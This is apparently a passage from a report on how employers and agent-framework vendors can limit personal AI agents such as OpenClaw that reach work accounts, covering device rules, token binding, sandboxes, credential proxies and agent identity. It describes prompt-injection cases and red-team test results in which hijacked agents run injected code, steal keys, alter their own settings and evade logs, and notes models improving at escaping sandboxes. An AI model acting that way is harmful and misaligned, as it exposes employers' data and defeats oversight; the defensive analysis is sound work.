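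An employer can still discipline the employee or sue for breach of contract. The outcome of such a lawsuit is uncertain. NRA Group, for example, lost all its claims against the two employees, including one that its passwords were trade secrets.

### Searching or wiping an employee's own computer

Owning data doesn't give an employer the right to open an employee's computer where that data is stored. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects the employee's machine as well as the company's, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts access to messages held by an online service. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York found that an employer had violated the Stored Communications Act by reading a former employee's private email, even though the password was saved on a company computer. An employer that finds the agent's private login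 on a work laptop shouldn't use it to look through the account.

Consent makes a large difference in the US. Many companies require employees to accept monitoring and remote wiping before they can read work email on a personal phone. Even without clear consent, employees who lose private files may have little recourse. In *Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes* (2014), a company wiped a former employee's iPhone, and a federal court in Texas rejected his claims under the Stored Communications Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court found that the first law doesn't protect files stored on the phone itself, and that the second doesn't cover the loss of his photos and contacts. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and state laws may give more protection.

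EU law gives employers less room to monitor staff. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that an employee's consent is seldom valid, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Employers therefore usually need another legal basis. They must also tell staff in advance what they monitor and use the least intrusive method that works. The authorities warned that monitoring a personal device can be unlawful if it captures information about the employee's private and family life. Wiping only the company's data from a phone is much easier to justify than wiping the whole device. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff.

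The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments apply in every EU country, set similar conditions in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An employer had read an engineer's messages, including private ones to family, in a chat account opened for customer inquiries. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the engineer's privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer gave advance notice of the monitoring and its extent.

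These rules make it hard for an employer to get access to an employee's home computer. The employee never enrolled it in a BYOD program, so the company has no software on it and no consent to access it, and it also holds other family members' messages. The employer can ask the employee to delete the work data and confirm the deletion in writing. In a US lawsuit, it can seek a court order for relevant files to be preserved or handed over. It has much more freedom over its own systems, where it can cancel access tokens and log how accounts are used, though in the EU it must tell staff about the logging first.

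## What should employers require?

An employer can't configure an employee's home computer, but it can decide which devices, apps and logins its own systems accept. Several employers first took the simpler step of telling staff not to use OpenClaw at all.

### Do bans work?

Wired reported in February 2026 that a Meta executive had told a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Jason Grad, who runs the internet proxy company Massive, told its 20 employees, before any of them had installed it, to keep it off company hardware and away from accounts linked to work. The software company Valere also banned it. Its chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could reach the company's cloud services and its clients' credit card details and code. Valere later let its research team try OpenClaw on an old computer.

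Grad's rule covers the agent in the example household because it uses a work calendar and a work chat. A rule that covered only laptops would miss the agent, since the employee never installed OpenClaw on the laptop.

Opponents of bans argue that people keep using the tools and stop telling anyone. According to Software AG's *Shadow AI Whitepaper 2024* (2024), half of the employees who use their own AI tools would continue even if the company banned those tools. UNLEASH's *Half of workers use unauthorized AI at work* (2024) reports the same survey of 6,000 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Germany, but applies the figure, 46%, to all of them. In the white paper, 75% of knowledge workers use AI, just over half of those use their own tools, and half of that group would ignore a ban, which comes to about 19% of knowledge workers.

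Both figures are people's predictions of what they would do, and they were thinking of chatbots. Anyone can open a chatbot on a private phone and retype a question, but an agent needs continuing access to the work account, which the employer can refuse.

Some people switch to other AI tools when an approved one is unavailable. *Looking for workarounds* (Kelly, 2026) cites an analysis of a November 2026 Microsoft 365 outage by CultureAI, which sells software for managing employees' AI use. During the outage, one in eleven users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant switched to another AI tool. Of those who switched, 40% used free accounts or tools that need no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. That group was about 1.2% of all Copilot users. Most users waited, but they knew the outage would end, and more might switch under a ban.

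In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of employees using unapproved AI said their direct managers knew about it. One reason they use it may be a lack of adequate approved tools. In the same survey, 52% of employees had approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

Two vendors have published before-and-after figures, and both look impressive:

- Aona AI reports that one customer's unapproved prompts fell from 446 to 32 in the 30 days after the customer blocked unwanted services and added checks to the approved ones.
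- CultureAI reports that 92% less patient data reached public AI tools at a healthcare group within a quarter, and credits on-screen guidance much more than blocking.

Neither vendor names its customer or describes a comparison group, and Aona AI's customer had only 13 "at-risk" users to begin with. The larger problem is that such software can count only what it monitors, so the figures would also improve if some of those employees moved to a computer at home.

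The evidence is too thin to show whether bans lead staff to hide their use of agents. A rule against connecting agents to employer systems without permission is still worth having, because staff can't follow a rule they haven't been told about. The rule needs account settings that enforce it and an easy way to ask for an exception.

### Managed devices and conditional access

The broadest control is to let staff open work data only on managed devices. Conditional access can enforce this by checking at sign-in for proof that the employer manages the device, such as a certificate installed during enrollment, and refusing access without it. A home computer running a personal agent then can't log in to company sites with a synced password. The same check on the VPN server stops an employee from using a copied VPN profile on that computer.

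Many device checks happen only at sign-in, so an employee can approve an agent on the managed laptop, pass the check, and send the resulting token to a provider's server or a home computer. Google's version can also check an app's later requests if the administrator turns that on, which narrows this gap. The check doesn't cover services with their own logins, like the code repository in the example household, unless the employer connects them to the company sign-in.

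The work laptop is the remaining gap because it passes every device check. If the employee has made it a node, the agent's commands come from an approved machine. The employer also has to control what runs on the laptop, by allowing only approved programs and not giving employees administrator rights. This blocks both OpenClaw's node software and private mesh VPNs. Blocking personal browser profiles, as Okta did after its 2023 breach, stops the browser from copying work passwords into an employee's personal Google account.

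### Approving apps and keys

Requiring an administrator to approve OAuth grants closes the route the household used to reach the calendar. It might also have stopped the Vercel attack, which began when an employee clicked "Allow All" for a consumer app. Microsoft's default settings require this approval for access to most company data. Employers on Google Workspace must set this up themselves by allowing only apps they have approved.

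It is harder to decide whether to approve a home-run agent than a commercial product. When an employee registers an app personally, the client ID identifies the registration, not the software behind it. An app called "Calendar helper" could be a small script today and an OpenClaw agent next month, with the same ID. An administrator who approves it is in effect trusting the employee, so it makes sense to approve only narrow scopes, for one person, with a set review date. Microsoft recommends a regular inventory of connected apps and alerts when an app gains more powerful permissions.

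Keys that employees create need separate rules, because no consent screen appears. Many code repositories let an organization refuse certain kinds of token or require them to expire. For the household's failing build, a read-only token for that one repository would be enough. An employer can also turn off IMAP, the protocol that many mail programs use to read a mailbox, so that an agent relying on a Gmail app password can't read the mail.

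None of this stops an agent that operates a signed-in browser, since the service sees an ordinary session. Only the device rules address that.

### Making stolen tokens less useful

Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, like a door key. A device-bound token also needs a private key, which the device creates and keeps, ideally in a security chip that doesn't let software copy it. The service ties the token to the matching public key. When the device uses or renews the token, it signs a message with the private key, and the service rejects the token without a valid signature. A thief who copies the token to another computer can't produce that signature, so the token doesn't work there.

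Tying a token to a key on the agent's computer is the best defense against infostealers, and it would have made the copied Slack session in the Disney case much less useful. It does little against someone who controls the agent, because commands on that computer can use the key just as the agent does. Both the app and the service also have to support the method. DPoP, an internet standard from 2023, describes one way to do it for OAuth, and Google and Microsoft offer versions of the method for some of their own products. A typical repository token is still plain text that works from anywhere.

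Short token lifetimes help where binding isn't available. If a token lasts a fixed 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief has 45 days on average to use it. With a 24-hour token, the average is 12 hours. Criminals often collect stolen logins in bulk and sell them later, as in the Snowflake thefts. A one-day token will usually have expired before anyone buys it.

Without a fixed limit on session length, a thief can keep renewing a stolen Microsoft refresh token indefinitely. Employers can prevent this by requiring a new sign-in after a set time, however active the session has been. An employer that does this and wants its approved agents to work overnight has to give the agents their own accounts with fewer permissions, and keep the strict limit for people.

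### Access to one application at a time

An employee's VPN login may give access to file servers and test machines the employee has never needed. With per-application access, a service between the laptop and the company checks the user and the device for each application and connects them only to that application.

For the household, this limits the damage in the two worst network cases, where the agent has the employee's remote-access login or can run commands on the laptop. In both, the agent can reach only the applications the employee is allowed to use. This measure doesn't protect those applications, or the calendar and chat, which were already on the internet.

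Even if the employer grants access one application at a time, an agent that can submit code to the repository may be able to reach other company systems indirectly. If build machines inside the company run that code, the employer should put those machines on a separate network and require approval before they run code from a new branch.

### When someone leaves

Some access keys keep working after an employee's company account is closed. To find them, the employer needs a list, made before the employee resigns, of who created each key, which service it is for, and when it expires. On the employee's last day, someone should delete their keys, check whether the employee installed any chat bots, and change any shared passwords.

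Expiry dates are a useful backup to a list of tokens. If every repository token lasts at most 30 days, one that nobody listed will stop working within a month.

### Microsoft's advice, on a computer the employer doesn't own

In February 2026, Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary personal and work computers. It added that most organizations may be right not to deploy it. Microsoft recommended that those that want to try it run it on a separate machine or virtual machine, give it its own accounts and only non-sensitive data, regularly check what it has stored, and be ready to rebuild the machine at any time.

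Microsoft wrote this advice mainly for companies that run the agent themselves, and it sells many of the products it suggests. The advice is still sound, and the experiments on poisoned memory support it. An employer can impose only part of it on an employee's own computer.

| Microsoft's advice | What the employer can impose on a home computer |
|---|---|
| Run the agent on an isolated machine | Nothing. It can ask the employee, but can't check |
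| Give it dedicated accounts | Almost all of it, because the employer issues work accounts and can refuse to let agents use the employee's own |
| Use only non-sensitive data | The limits on the agent's work account, though the employee can still paste in anything |
| Monitor the agent's memory and instructions | Nothing on the machine. It can log what the agent's work account does |
| Back up and rebuild | It can revoke the agent's tokens and issue new ones only after the employee confirms a rebuild |

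An owner rebuilding an agent after an attack should restore a backup made before the attack or start with an empty memory. Microsoft points out that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder leaves out the credentials, while a backup of the whole OpenClaw folder includes them. The workspace backup is safer to store, but it contains the agent's memory, including any false notes an attacker planted before the backup was made. Reinstalling also doesn't cancel stolen tokens, so the employer has to revoke the old ones.

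An employer that wants an employee to experiment can buy a small computer for the purpose, give it its own test accounts, and keep it as company property. The employer can then enforce all of Microsoft's advice. The machine needn't be expensive, as Valere's old computer shows.

### Approved alternatives

OpenAI's Dots, which are vendor-hosted agents, may be the most widely available approved alternative. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, each one has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

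An employer that uses ChatGPT Enterprise may already allow its staff to use agents by default. Since 18 November 2026, members of eligible workspaces can use Dots unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) explains that each member still has to set up their own agent, and warns that a role with access to Dots can override another that denies it. An administrator who switches Dots off for one group should therefore check its members' other roles.

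Cost is harder to judge. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) reports that billing for Enterprise customers starts on 14 January 2027 and that OpenAI had published no dollar rates by 19 November. Tasks that a dot hands to other parts of ChatGPT already cost extra.

Approval doesn't make an agent immune to prompt injection, because an approved agent reads the same untrusted text as a personal agent at home. It does give the employer a contract, some control and a way to switch the agent off. Administrators can stop members from importing cookies and passwords from another browser, and can block every website except those on a list, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. Since October, they have also been able to review and disable outside applications on one page, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT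 Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Connected apps keep the member's own permissions in the source system, as OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains. If an employee can open every folder in the company's shared drive, their agent may be able to read them all, so it is worth tidying up those folders before anyone connects an agent.

Competing products have similar controls. In November, Anthropic's Claude Enterprise gained the ability to limit access to approved internet addresses and sign users out remotely, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026).

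A personal version of an approved product can look just like the company's. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month personal subscription, and Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager. An employee could save a work password there and have a personal dot open the expenses site, with no OAuth request for an administrator to refuse. OpenAI requires people who join a company workspace to migrate or deactivate their personal one, but only if the company has verified its web domain, and this requirement may well not cover an account under a private email address. Company rules should therefore specify which accounts staff may use, since "Dots are allowed" would cover both personal and company accounts.

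A work agent also will not do everything the household wanted. The employee connected the work calendar so that the agent could plan family errands around meetings. The employer could meet that need more safely by letting staff share their free and busy times with a private calendar. The home agent would see that Tuesday at two is taken, but not the meeting's title, notes or link.

### Employees who use their own devices

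Staff who already have a company laptop can easily meet a requirement to use managed devices. Others have to enroll a personal computer, accept a company machine or lose access. Enrollment can let the employer see which programs are installed or wipe the device, which is a lot to ask for access to email. On phones, a separate work profile is a fairer compromise, because the employer controls the work apps and can delete them without touching family photos.

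Device management is hardest for contractors, because each client may want to manage the same laptop. A virtual desktop, a company-run computer that appears in a window, keeps files off the laptop and avoids the need to enroll it. But an agent that can operate the laptop could still read the work on its screen.

An employer should pay for the restrictions it imposes. If 12 of 50 employees each need a $1,000 laptop that lasts four years, the hardware costs $3,000 a year, not counting support. That may be less than the cost of the disputes that follow when an employer tries to inspect computers it doesn't own. California also requires employers to reimburse necessary work expenses.

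### The example household again

Each control below closes one route from the household to the employer's systems, on the assumption that the agent or the employee will try to use it. The last column shows what the employer still has to accept or handle another way.

| Route | Control that closes it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar permission | Administrator approval of apps | An agent that reads the calendar in a signed-in browser |
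| Work chat connector | Approval of apps in the chat service's own settings | Messages the employee copies to the agent by hand |
| Repository token | Read-only tokens for one repository, with an expiry date | Reading that code from anywhere until the token expires |
| Work sites in the agent's browser, including synced passwords | Company sign-in that accepts only managed devices | Services that have their own password |
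| VPN login on the agent's computer | A device certificate that software can't copy off the laptop | Any other remote-access tool the company forgot to restrict |
| Work laptop as a node | Only approved programs on the laptop | Remote control through an approved program, if the employee allows it |
| Stolen token used on another computer | Device-bound tokens, or short lifetimes where a service doesn't support them | An intruder who works through the agent's own computer |
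| Access after the employee leaves | Revoking tokens and deleting the listed keys | Transcripts and copied files at home |

Even with every control in place, the employee can still photograph a screen or retype a document for the agent. But that takes effort each time, while the connections in the table run unattended all night.

### A policy for 50 people

A company of this size may have one part-time administrator, so the rules have to be short enough for staff to remember. This version would fit on a page:

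1. Use work accounts only on company devices, or on your phone in the work profile we set up.
2. Don't connect a personal AI agent to a work account, whether it runs at home or at a provider. This includes browsers, passwords and keys.
3. Use the company's AI account for work. If it can't do what you need, ask, and we will answer within two working days.
4. Don't install agent software or a private VPN on a work laptop.
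5. Keys for company services must expire within 30 days and go on the shared list.
6. If you have already connected an agent, tell us this month. We will help you disconnect it, and you won't be in trouble.
7. If a computer that has held work logins is infected or behaves strangely, call us the same day. We will cancel the logins first and ask questions later.

Rule 6 matters most in the first month, because the administrator can't find every agent without the staff's help.

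The administrator then needs to turn on two-factor authentication, require approval for new apps, review the apps already connected, turn off IMAP and block personal browser profiles on laptops. According to OpenAI, apps and plugins are on by default in ChatGPT Business, so a company that uses it should switch off those nobody needs. Rule 1 may cost more than the others, because device checks usually come only with the more expensive Microsoft and Google subscriptions. A company that can't afford them yet should start by requiring approval for new apps, which is free and closes the route used in the Vercel breach.

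A larger employer should add the controls that need staff to run them: device-bound tokens, per-application access in place of the VPN, separate accounts for approved agents, and isolated build machines. It should also test whether its list of keys is complete by checking what access ten recent leavers still have. Microsoft has published search queries that find OpenClaw on company computers, installed skills, and newly approved high-privilege apps. It also recommends a written plan for responding to a hijacked agent. For an agent at home, that plan should start with the work accounts, because they are the only part the employer can shut off without the employee's help.

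## What should agent frameworks and vendors require?

Employers control their own accounts and devices, but framework developers choose what an agent run at home may do by default. Email, chat and calendar providers choose which permissions an employee can give it.

### OpenClaw's defaults and vulnerability policy

In their documentation, OpenClaw's maintainers assume one trusted operator or team per gateway and call the lack of approval prompts for commands "intentional UX" (user experience). Owners can turn approvals on, but the maintainers describe them as a check on what the operator meant to do, and recommend sandboxing or a separate machine to protect against an attacker.

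By default, an OpenClaw agent outside a sandbox can list, read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. IMDA advises people to run several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for code, instead of one all-powerful agent. On OpenClaw, a family agent can still reach a work agent's messages on the same gateway unless the owner also restricts access to sessions. Putting the two agents on separate gateways under different user accounts separates them more firmly, and putting them on separate computers is firmer still.

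OpenClaw's maintainers normally close a report of prompt injection without action unless the injected text also bypasses a login check, a policy or a sandbox. Suppose text in an email causes an employee's agent to forward their work chat to a stranger. If the employee has allowed the agent to read the chat and send email, every step used a permission the employee granted, so under this policy there is no bug to fix. Prompt injection can still be part of a recognized flaw. Snyk, a company that catalogs flaws in software packages, lists one in which an attacker could use a prompt-injected model to change protected operator settings.

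### Why the maintainers drew the line there

Steinberger explains in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, that the project needed a quick way to sort security reports. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026 it received 1,309 reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The maintainers closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical (87%) as invalid. Many described intended behavior, such as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution). A written trust model lets volunteers close these reports quickly and spend their time on real bugs.

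The figures show why the project needs some policy, but not that this one is right. The maintainers count reports of intended behavior as invalid, and critics dispute whether some of that behavior should be intended.

The maintainers also have a security argument. Their documentation tells owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to think about the model last, on the assumption that someone can manipulate the model. Pirch and colleagues make the same assumption and also want limits that hold whatever the model does, but they disagree with OpenClaw about who should set those limits. They think the average user lacks the expertise to choose stricter settings, so the software should be secure when first installed.

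Steinberger's reply to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, shows how much the dispute depends on defaults. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they gave the agents administrator rights, disabled guardrails, allowed broad use of the command line and left out sandboxing, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. If that description is accurate, his complaint about administrator rights and guardrails is fair. But the other two conditions are close to what ordinary users get, since OpenClaw runs commands without asking and doesn't use a sandbox unless the owner turns it on. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is also off by default, according to ClawBeat.

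The assumption that an agent has one trusted user is also getting harder to maintain now that several people can share a session. OpenClaw can give each teammate a role that limits what they can do, but its maintainers don't consider these roles strong enough to separate people who distrust each other.

### How four frameworks did in tests

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar projects. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot has a small codebase, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container. The researchers used the recommended settings, which for Nanobot included a sandbox that is off by default. They restored each virtual machine to a clean copy before every test and used an operating system monitor to see what the agent actually did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

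The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each framework. Some attacks didn't apply because the framework lacks the relevant feature.

| What the attack tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach other users' data, another skill's data or the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
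| Reach the agent's own code, settings and keys | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Message strangers or open any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Alter or evade logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw's maintainers could fairly object that 11 of the 16 attacks came from a second person who was allowed to message the agent, and that OpenClaw doesn't claim to protect an owner from such a person. The other five came from a malicious skill, a realistic danger for a single owner, and all five worked. The first 11 also matter to a single owner if planted text can get the agent to make the same requests.

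The choice of model affected OpenClaw's results more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main tests used Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download. When the researchers repeated the OpenClaw tests with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked. To save money, they didn't rewrite the failed attacks, so a determined attacker might have done better. With IronClaw, GPT-5.5 prevented only one of the seven attacks that had worked before. The tests used an April version of OpenClaw, and the maintainers have fixed many flaws since then, including those found in the Trail of Bits audit.

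### What a sandbox can and can't protect

A sandbox gives a program a restricted view of the computer. It can hide the owner's files, leave out the passwords and settings that programs normally inherit, and allow connections only to listed addresses. In the third row of the table, OpenClaw without a sandbox failed every test, while the three sandboxed frameworks stopped 13 of 15 attacks.

The usual weakness of a sandbox is that it doesn't cover everything the agent uses. IronClaw isolates the tools it calls directly, but not those it reaches through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI models in a standard format. Similarly, the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restricts the shell commands the agent runs but not its file tools or MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. NemoClaw avoids most of this problem by putting the whole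 agent in a container.

A container also shares the core of its host computer's operating system, and programs sometimes escape the container. IMDA therefore advises against relying on a container alone and recommends restricting outgoing connections as well.

NemoClaw's 11 failures show a further limit of sandboxing. The container protected the computer fairly well, but most of the other attacks used things the agent needs for its work, such as its memory, its sessions and the right to send messages. In the example household, a perfect sandbox would keep a hijacked agent out of the family's photos, but an agent allowed to read the work chat and send messages could still copy the chat to a stranger.

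### Containment built into Windows

An operating system can set limits that the agent framework doesn't have to enforce. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published on 2 June, announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. A developer writes down what an agent may access, and Windows enforces it in one of two ways:

- **Process isolation** confines code the model has written to certain files and internet domains. It is meant for quick jobs such as coding.
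- **Session isolation** gives the agent its own Windows session and user account, so it doesn't share the owner's desktop, clipboard or keyboard input. Windows records what the agent does under that account.

Microsoft plans to add small virtual machines for riskier work, because research suggests that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. OpenClaw's gateway and node software can already run on MXC, and so can NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs always-on agents under set limits. Microsoft gave no test results, so there is nothing to compare with the table above.

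Employers can require session isolation through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, but only on computers they manage. That includes the work laptop but not the computer in the household's cupboard. An employer that allowed a node on the laptop could confine it to a few folders and see the agent's actions separately from the employee's. Session isolation would also help a private owner who wants a work agent and a family agent on the same PC.

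### Keeping the real keys away from the agent

IMDA advises against giving an agent any real credentials, even ones created specially for it. Instead, it recommends credential injection, which would work like this for the household's repository token:

1. The owner stores the real token in a vault that the agent can't open, and gives the agent a meaningless placeholder.
2. The agent sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy, which is a program that relays traffic.
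3. The proxy checks whether its rules allow that request to that address.
4. If they do, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to the repository.
5. The proxy passes the repository's answer back to the agent, without the token.

An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it has gets only the placeholder. The proxy can also enforce finer rules than the repository's own permissions support, such as letting the agent read only build logs. To do this, the proxy must be able to read the request, so the agent's software must connect to it directly or trust its certificate.

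NemoClaw keeps credentials where the agent can't directly read them, and the attack that tried to collect keys failed against it. An infostealer on the same computer may still be able to copy them, because they are stored in plain text.

Credential injection is better at preventing credential theft than misuse. A hijacked agent can still send any request the proxy allows while the attacker controls it. Injection also doesn't help when an agent operates the employee's signed-in browser, because the session cookie is already in the browser profile. Frameworks that support both credential injection and browser control should at least make browser control the harder one to turn on for a work site.

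### Limits the agent can't change

An agent that can edit its own settings can remove its limits. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, an attacker got OpenClaw and IronClaw to change their configuration, and got every framework except Nanobot to alter its logs. NemoClaw's configuration is part of the container image, so the agent can't rewrite it from inside the container.

IMDA recommends putting the off switch, the rules for outgoing connections and the logging in a separate system that the agent can't access. At home, this could be as simple as having a second user account on the same computer own the settings and log files, and letting the agent's account only add lines to the log. IMDA also warned in May that OpenClaw kept its logs by default in a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart. Anyone investigating a leak would want to copy the logs before restarting.

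Approvals should also be enforced by a program that holds back a command until someone taps a button on a phone, not by an instruction like the one Summer Yue gave. IMDA suggests testing such limits by deliberately asking the agent to do something forbidden, such as open a file it shouldn't see. An owner can do this in a few minutes after each update.

### Vetting skills

IMDA's definition of a trustworthy skill covers its publisher, source code that anyone can inspect, and proof that the download was built from that code. A skill that requests more access than it needs for its purpose should count as risky. Few hobbyists will check all this by hand, so the marketplace has to do most of the checking.

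Automated checks miss some malware and wrongly flag some safe skills. Steinberger reports that the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in about a month, around 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. A stricter scanner would block more malware but also produce more appeals for a mostly volunteer team to handle.

Pirch and colleagues propose limiting what a skill can do after installation, much as phones do with apps. A weather skill would declare that it needs one web address, and the framework would deny it access to email. One weakness is that people may grant permissions just to dismiss the prompt, as they do on phones. The framework would also have to stop a skill from replacing a trusted tool with its own version, which even NemoClaw doesn't do. Still, a framework could refuse some combinations of permissions outright. A good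 place to start would be skills that both read private messages and contact an address their author chose.

### Giving the agent its own identity

Limits on the home computer don't help an administrator who sees only the employee's name in the logs. One solution is to give the agent its own account on the work service.

In Claude Tag, which puts Anthropic's Claude model into a team's Slack channels, Claude acts under its own identity instead of the user's. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for this. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person has logged off, and when several people direct one agent, it is not obvious whose permissions it should use. Claude posts under its own name and uses service accounts that an administrator has set up. Each private channel has a separate identity with its own permissions and memory. The administrator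 can revoke an identity in one step, which ends its access everywhere, and its actions appear separately in each connected service's logs.

The drawback is that someone in a channel who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it for them, if the administrator has given that channel access. Anthropic advises administrators to set each channel's permissions to suit its least privileged member, but this takes care, and a new member may have less access than anyone already there.

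The household's agent is much closer to a direct message to Claude Tag, which Anthropic still runs on the employee's own account, with that person's connections and name. Only the first of Anthropic's two reasons, that agents act while nobody is there, applies to a personal agent, but it applies fully. Work platforms could let an employee create a limited sub-account, labeled as an agent's, that the administrator can see and switch off. The employee would lose little, and the agent's messages would no longer look as if the employee had written them.

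### Agents that declare themselves: Amazon and Muse

A platform can set rules for agents only if it can recognize them. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in their user-agent string, and limit them to the public parts of its website, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon argued that it needs this to protect customers and control who uses its private servers, in a passage quoted by Educated Guesswork.

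In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, a vendor-hosted agent, from shopping in its store. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse. Perplexity took the opposing view in an earlier dispute with Amazon, arguing that an agent has its user's permissions and needs no others. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* adds that critics see such rules as a way to protect Amazon's own shopping assistant.

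By late November, Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to Amazon's block on the Muse shopping bot, and the main issues were advertising and search (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but the talks support the critics' point that a platform can have other reasons for shutting out an agent. Microsoft and Google sell their own AI assistants alongside the email and calendars that employees might connect to a personal agent. A work platform should therefore require agents to identify themselves and let the employer decide which ones to admit.

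The law currently gives vendors a reason to do the opposite. The August ruling on Perplexity's browser assistant depended on the fact that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) concludes that companies offering agents should avoid direct connections between their servers and other companies' sites. A vendor that follows this advice will have its agent work through the employee's browser, where an administrator can hardly tell the agent from the employee. Amazon has since gone back to court and accuses Perplexity of misleading the judges about its servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon proves this, the advice may change.

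A cryptographic signature on each request would be harder to fake than a user-agent string, but it wouldn't expose an agent that doesn't identify itself and behaves like Chrome. So a platform would have to make it worthwhile for agents to identify themselves, for instance by giving declared agents a stable connection and slowing down undeclared automation.

### Short permissions, and none overnight

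IMDA recommends single-use tokens that cover a narrow task and expire quickly. Anthropic plans something similar for Claude Tag, which would let a user approve one sensitive action without widening the agent's permanent access. Both approaches conflict with how people use personal agents, because an owner who has to approve a new token for every errand will soon look for a permanent one. Gogcli users, for example, are already advised to grant broad access.

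A service could ease this by setting different rules for reading and writing. Muse, for example, asks its user before it sends an email or spends money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. That protects people from unwanted purchases, but an employer also has to worry about what an agent reads. Every unprompted request that NewCore recorded from its Grok Bots only read data, so a rule like Muse's would not have stopped any of them.

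Unattended access to work accounts should be off by default. A newly connected app would work only while the employee is signed in and active, and would need a separate permission, with an end date, to run on a timer. The employee in the example household would see a question such as "Let this app read your calendar when you're not here, until 31 January?" Some employees would click Allow without thinking, but an administrator could then list every app with unattended access, and a forgotten agent would stop when its permission expired. IMDA similarly warns against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially one that can run commands or use accounts.

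Administrators need controls over the agent as well as its tokens. Claude Tag lets administrators turn the agent off in particular channels, decide which staff may use it and block connections to any address they haven't approved. It also records each scheduled routine, each change to memory and each network request made with the agent's credentials. Employers should expect the same controls and records from any vendor-hosted agent that connects to work accounts.

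### Standards for agent permissions

These measures would be much easier to adopt if every service handled agents the same way. In May 2026, IMDA wrote that standard protocols for detailed, role-based access by agents were "still in development", which made it hard to restrict an agent's actions tightly.

Some of the needed standards have existed for years. A 2020 extension to OAuth lets a token name both the person and the software acting for them, so that logs can distinguish the employee from the agent. Another, from 2023, lets an app request permission for one action on one specific item instead of a broad scope. Neither helps until the services that hold the data support it. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on how automated programs can prove their identity to websites. In February 2026, NIST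 asked for public comments on how organizations should identify and authorize AI agents.

In the meantime, vendors are building their own agent identity systems. Windows can tie an agent to an identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, while Anthropic ties Claude's identity to a Slack channel. An employer that uses both has two kinds of agent identity to manage, and neither covers an OpenClaw agent that an employee runs at home.

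### What can a framework enforce on its owner?

OpenClaw is open source, so anyone running it can change any default or remove a check from the code. Its documentation treats anyone who can edit the gateway's settings as a trusted operator, and on a home computer that person is the employee. No framework can therefore guarantee to an employer that its agents will stay away from work accounts.

Defaults matter because many owners never change them. OpenClaw publishes a stricter starting configuration that blocks commands, limits file access to the workspace and makes the gateway reachable only from the computer it runs on, but an owner has to find it and paste it in. If it were the default, owners would have to loosen it one feature at a time, and some would never enable commands. Others would turn off all the restrictions at the first error message, as some people did when OpenClaw refused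 outside connections. A strict default works best if the owner can relax one limit for one task and the error message explains how.

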